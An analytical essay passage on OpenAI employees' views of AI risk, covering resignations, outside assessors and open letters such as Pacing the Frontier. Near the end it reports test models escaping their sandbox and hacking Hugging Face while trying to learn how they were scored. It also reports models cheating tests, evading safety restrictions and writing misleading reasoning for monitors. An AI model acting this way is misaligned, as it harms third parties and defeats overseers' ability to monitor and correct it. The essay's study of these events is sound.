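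Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies did not know how to do this, "but other people do".

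Robinson's disagreement with OpenAI was close to Leike's. Altman and Brockman had told Leike in reply that the company would learn from testing real systems. Robinson spent more than two more years helping OpenAI do this and concluded that this approach was no longer good enough. He described his colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices. Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, read the essay as criticizing Silicon Valley's habits as much as OpenAI's.

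OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It could point to the cancelled Astra launch that week. Robinson could answer that testing a finished model and then holding it back is still trial and error, though safer, because the errors happen before the public can use the model.

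Some people who discussed the essay online were more interested in Robinson's finances than in the argument. 爱范儿 quoted one who wanted everyone who left an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they owned and had sold. It's a fair question about why people speak when they do, although the answer would not show whether Robinson was right about safety. The essay is also evidence that the old exit terms had gone, because it would have broken the lifelong ban on criticism that OpenAI dropped in 2024.

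Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". He therefore joined in about spring 2023, shortly before OpenAI announced Superalignment, and stayed through the departures of 2024. He suggests that by late 2026 few of the others who stayed were left.

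The remark reflects hiring as well as departures. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023. Even if it had kept all of them while growing to 5,000, they would make up only about 15% of the staff. Most of Robinson's colleagues had never worked with Leike or Sutskever and knew about the arguments of 2024 only secondhand.

### Outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, before the firings, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop the plan or restrict METR. OpenAI kept the plan, and in mid-November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

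Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and can publish its findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. These are real limits, since a company embarrassed by a finding may be tempted to call it confidential. Even so, the scheme gives people outside OpenAI's management a way to learn about dangers inside the company and warn others, which safety-concerned staff had wanted since at least the Right to Warn letter.

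METR, which Beth Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI, can now examine the company using assessors who do not depend on it for their salaries or equity. OpenAI can end their access, but doing so quietly would be harder than quietly dismissing a member of staff.

The assessors cannot entirely replace internal critics. They are outsiders with a limited remit at a large company, and they need employees to explain which results look strange and which tests the company rushed. Korbak did this during the Hugging Face investigation. If his former colleagues believe that he lost his job for talking to METR, they may answer the assessors' questions cautiously and volunteer nothing. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clear rules on how its employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help the assessors as much as the staff.

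## What is known about the beliefs of those who stayed?

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how likely OpenAI's employees thought a catastrophe was, either before or after the 2024 departures, though OpenAI may have asked them privately. Such a survey is possible, since at least one smaller AI company has published its own staff's estimates of the chance of extinction. Without one, outsiders can't calculate how far opinion at OpenAI moved or tell whether any individual changed their mind.

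The closest thing to an earlier measurement is a 2021 survey of AI safety and strategy researchers that recorded where they worked. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports median answers of 20% and 30% to the survey's two questions about the risk from AI. But the respondents were specialists at several organisations, any who worked at OpenAI could have left by 2024, and nobody seems to have surveyed the same people again.

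When about 90% of OpenAI's employees had signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, only five of the nine people still at the company who had written a paper on interpreting language models had signed it. This suggests that safety researchers were slower than their colleagues to back Altman. The comparison is crude, because some of the other four may have signed later that day and the letter was about who should run the company rather than safety.

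### Kokotajlo's warning about groupthink

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counted as a reasonable view inside OpenAI was "shaped by what the majority thinks" and by people's incentives. He wasn't surprised that AI companies had concluded that their winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity, since "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

He offered an explanation but did not name anyone who had changed their mind. He knew about the months after April mainly through friends who still worked there, and he was talking about AI companies in general. If he was right, the same pressure existed at OpenAI before anyone left, so the departures could have strengthened it but not created it.

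Evidence that OpenAI's staff still worry about catastrophe doesn't refute his claim, because someone can believe that OpenAI should win the race and also think AI is extremely dangerous. Fear of a careless competitor is one of the most common reasons for wanting a careful company to win. Better evidence against his claim would be staff arguing that OpenAI should slow down even if its competitors did not.

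### What stayers said in 2024 and 2025

There is very little evidence of what remaining staff believed in the first eighteen months after the May resignations. Four current employees signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024, all anonymously. OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) attributes to the protesters as a group an estimate of up to a 70% chance of catastrophic harm. That estimate was Kokotajlo's own, so it is not evidence of what the four current employees believed.

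In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted four signatories among OpenAI's current staff, none of them from its leadership, compared with six at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. The small gap between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that signatures are a poor measure of worry, since Anthropic had hired several of OpenAI's most worried researchers. Few people at any AI company were willing to call publicly for a ban on their employer's main project.

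That month, Achiam objected to subpoenas that OpenAI's lawyers had sent to nonprofits that criticised the company. Replying to a recipient who had complained on X, he wrote that, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he would say that this did not seem great. He had written in 2024 that people at AI companies were free to discuss catastrophe in public, so he evidently thought that criticising his employer's conduct was riskier. OpenAI nevertheless made him its chief futurist a few months later.

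### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It is by far the largest public record of what people at OpenAI think about dangerous AI.

The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing most of the work of building their successors. They saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve too fast for people to understand or control it. They thought society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

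Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They proposed no limit on training and no threshold for starting a slowdown, and they asked nothing of their own employers. People could sign whether they thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary or wanted one immediately.

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces comments that fourteen named OpenAI employees and one anonymous one left on the Pacing the Frontier site. They included both safety staff and staff who train models. Leo Gao, who had worked on the Superalignment team, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. David Clyde, who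 trains new models, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

Others were much more guarded. Achiam thought the idea was worth serious consideration but hoped the controls would not be "expansive or excessive". Dylan Moore, who works on robotics, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Joseph Krisciunas called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology.

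### What share of OpenAI signed?

The list had 1,134 names on the evening of 28 July, 330 of them from OpenAI. The site showed 1,171 soon afterwards, and Willison gave a total of 1,324 a few days later. In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues put the final number from OpenAI at 394.

It is harder to say how many people worked at OpenAI that month. The Information's organisation chart, updated on 16 July, showed roughly 4,500, but the March version had the same number, so the figure was probably out of date. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people in March to about 8,000 by the end of the year. If it hired at a steady pace, it had about 6,100 by late July. LinkedIn listed 10,473 people, but that count relies on users' own profiles and may include contractors and former staff.

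| Basis for the headcount | Employees | Share if 330 signed | Share if 394 signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information's chart | 4,500 | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Steady hiring from March to December | 6,100 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| LinkedIn profiles | 10,473 | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The middle row is probably closest, which would mean about one employee in fifteen eventually signed. LinkedIn's figures are more useful for comparing companies, since the errors should be roughly similar for each. Andrew Trask used them to calculate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

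The other fourteen in every fifteen may still have been concerned. Some may have missed the statement in its first few days, disliked the idea of government control, or thought its wording too weak to bother with. Zvi also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

### Stayers and later hires

The list gives names and often job titles, but no starting dates, so it is impossible to count all the stayers. The stayers who signed include Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Gao, Achiam and David Robinson, who also signed, were at OpenAI before the departures. Jasmine Wang, Korbak and Balesni signed but joined later.

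About 30 of the roughly 270 named signatories from OpenAI are also credited in the GPT-4 technical report, which OpenAI published in March 2023, though one or two may be different people with the same name. This count is a lower limit on the number of stayers who signed. The true number is higher, because the GPT-4 credits leave out Robinson and anyone who joined after the report but before May 2024.

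Those 30 people are about 11% of OpenAI's named signatories. If all 770 people who worked at OpenAI in November 2023 had stayed, they would have made up 13% of a staff of 6,100, but many had left. Stayers therefore probably signed about as readily as later hires, and perhaps more so. The comparison is rough because the headcount is an estimate, but it gives no sign that long service at OpenAI had made people less willing to express concern.

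A smaller group provides a better test. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", Superalignment's best-known paper, had five authors still at OpenAI at the end of August 2024. Four of them signed as OpenAI employees in July 2026: Gao, Bowen Baker, Manas Joglekar and Adrien Ecoffet. The fifth may have signed anonymously or left the company. Even on the lowest estimate of headcount, the signing rate across OpenAI was about a tenth as high.

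Three of the paper's seven other authors also signed. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner signed from Anthropic, and Willison lists Sutskever, who runs his own company. Some of the other four may have been ineligible because of where they worked, so the higher signing rate among those who stayed doesn't show that they were more worried. Still, four of the five who stayed signed a warning about losing control of AI, which would be unlikely if only complacent people had stayed on the Superalignment team.

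Schulman, Saunders, Markov and Steven Bills, who had all left OpenAI in 2024, signed as well. By then Saunders also worked for Anthropic. Two years after the split, people who had left and people who had stayed publicly agreed on a mild statement. They may still have disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, or whether OpenAI could be trusted to prevent one.

### Other reasons for the signatures

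Concern about AI had clearly not disappeared at OpenAI by July 2026. But the number of signatures cannot show whether that concern had declined and then recovered, and several things besides the departures could have produced that number.

Most of the signatories were probably later hires, since the company had grown several times over. Korbak and colleagues credit one of them, Wang, with coining "pacing" as a term for a deliberate slowdown, so some of the concern came from later hires.

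The technology had changed too. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, in remarks collected by Zvi, wrote that he used to wish it was easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it was harder. An employee could have held the same views since 2023 about what would make AI dangerous, and become more worried because those conditions had arrived.

On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that two of its test models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company's systems, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The company was Hugging Face. The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on their own message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have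 been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The Information reported two days after the disclosure that the hack had spooked OpenAI's employees. In August a source told Axios that the hack had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely, and that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The joint statement might have attracted far fewer names if it had been published a month earlier. Its organisers must have started work before the disclosure, though, because they could not have drafted it and recruited more than a thousand people across rival companies in a week without some preparation.

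OpenAI also endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. Employees who signed were publicly agreeing with the chief executive, the chief scientist and the chief research officer, and some may have signed because their bosses had.

| Open letter | Current OpenAI signatories | Approximate share of staff | Position of OpenAI's management |
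|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for Altman's return, November 2023 | 747 | 97% | Executives wanted him back |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 4, all anonymous | 0.5% | Pointed to its existing safeguards |
| Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | 4 | 0.1% | No leader signed |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 394 | 4–9% | Endorsed it |

OpenAI's staff have signed letters in large numbers only when management agreed with them. The size of the demands also varied between letters, and four letters are too few to separate the effect of the demands from that of management's position. But the rise from 4 signatures to 394 in nine months is too steep to measure how many people became worried in that time.

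The wording also made the 2026 statement easier to sign. In 2023 Altman and hundreds of others had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which compared "the risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war. The 2026 statement did not mention extinction. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained of "softpedaling". He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents when some signatories meant the end of humanity. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. An OpenAI employee who signed could therefore put the risk of catastrophe at almost anything above a few per cent.

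### Fears about unreleased models

By November some employees had much more specific worries. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests.

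The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests they are trained to pass, which can include getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced models also showed less of their written reasoning and sometimes wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

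Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profits first. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

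These views go well beyond the July statement and are close to what Leike wrote when he resigned. But Mills did not report how many of the sources worked at OpenAI or how many had been there in 2024, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or a thousand. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

Altman and Pachocki had also become more open about slowing down. Pachocki, the most senior research leader among those who stayed, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Mills quoted Altman calling the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. However, because the limits would apply to every company, they would leave OpenAI's competitive position much as it was.

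### Testing the explanations

The departures must have had some effect on the average view of the safety staff in 2024. Between a third and a half of them left, several because they had lost faith in the company, so the average could have stayed the same only if the rest were just as worried and distrustful. The signatures from Superalignment's remaining authors suggest that those who stayed and those who left differed less than the phrase "evaporative cooling" implies, at least in how dangerous they thought AI was. They may have differed more in how much they trusted OpenAI's leaders, which the statement did not cover.

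The departures had very little direct effect on average opinion across the whole company. If all 22 people in the table of departures had stayed at OpenAI and signed, the company's share would have risen from 3.3% to 3.5% on Trask's figures, still far below Anthropic's 9.8%. Sorting could explain more of the gap if it also affected who applied. A worried graduate choosing an employer in 2025 knew that Leike had left OpenAI for Anthropic and why. But Anthropic had recruited people with these concerns since its founding, so it would probably have had the higher share anyway.

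Conformity is harder to test. If people adopt the views of those around them, the safety researchers whom OpenAI moved into other teams should have become less worried than those who stayed together, but nobody has published a list of who went where. Gao, Baker and Joglekar continued to work on alignment among people who took the risk seriously, so their continued concern could reflect either conformity or stubbornness. Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's releases until he came to think its method unsafe, is slightly better evidence against conformity.

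Conformity can also make people more worried. Once OpenAI's most senior researchers had signed, concern about losing control of AI was respectable throughout the company. Schulman wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone would know what others thought and know that others knew it too. This would matter little if AI researchers had already known how many of their colleagues were worried.

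The evidence poorly fits a simple account of self-justification, which means deciding that a job is better in order to feel comfortable about keeping it. If stayers had reassured themselves that AI was not very dangerous, Pachocki, Chen and Gao probably would not have warned of losing control of it. OpenAI's most senior staff generally have the most equity and so the strongest reason to play down the danger, yet several of them signed. A researcher named Marks said something similar about Anthropic when he resigned that September, telling colleagues and the public that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Senior people may be more concerned because they see more of the unreleased models.

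A subtler form of self-justification, close to what Kokotajlo described, is still possible. Someone can accept that AI is extremely dangerous and still feel comfortable at OpenAI by blaming the race, because then no single company is at fault and only governments can fix the problem. The July statement takes this position. It may also be correct, since a careful company's rivals can cut corners, as Adler had argued. It is therefore impossible to tell from the signatures whether a particular person holds this view because the argument is good, because it is convenient, or both.

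Four current employees signed the Right to Warn letter less than three weeks after Leike explained his resignation. The timing is weak evidence that the departures alarmed those who stayed, but anger over the exit agreements in the same weeks could also explain the signatures. Few current staff spoke out that autumn, while Brundage, Ngo and Campbell were leaving. This fits the short burst of objections followed by a decline that Hirschman's theory predicts, though four signatures are a very small burst.

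The much larger response came two years later, days after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. None of the 15 comments from OpenAI employees mentions the departures, and most are about the speed of progress or the race. The departures may have led some of those who stayed to take the break-in more seriously, but nobody has asked them. Nothing in the public record suggests that the resignations alarmed them as much as the models did.

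Employee silence fits the record best. Every current OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter criticising AI companies did so anonymously. In 2026, when signatories were supporting something that management had endorsed, only about 18% of those from OpenAI hid their names, compared with 26% of those from other companies. The sources who in November accused executives of losing touch were again anonymous. Employees seem less willing to be identified when they are criticising their employer.

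The comments from July follow the same pattern. A week after the break-in, none of the 15 from OpenAI mentioned it or criticised the company. A Meta employee called the break-in an "undeniable warning sign", and a Google employee worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as viemccoy came closer to doing either than the official comments did, writing that recent events had shown the need to spend more on alignment than "we thought".

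Fear is only one possible reason staff stayed quiet in public. Most people avoid criticising their employer publicly, OpenAI was still investigating the break-in, and the statement was about government policy. They may also have been arguing constantly at work, if the company was as open before the October firings as Korbak and colleagues described. The firings came between the July statement and Mills's report in November, and could have made employees more cautious about speaking under their own names.
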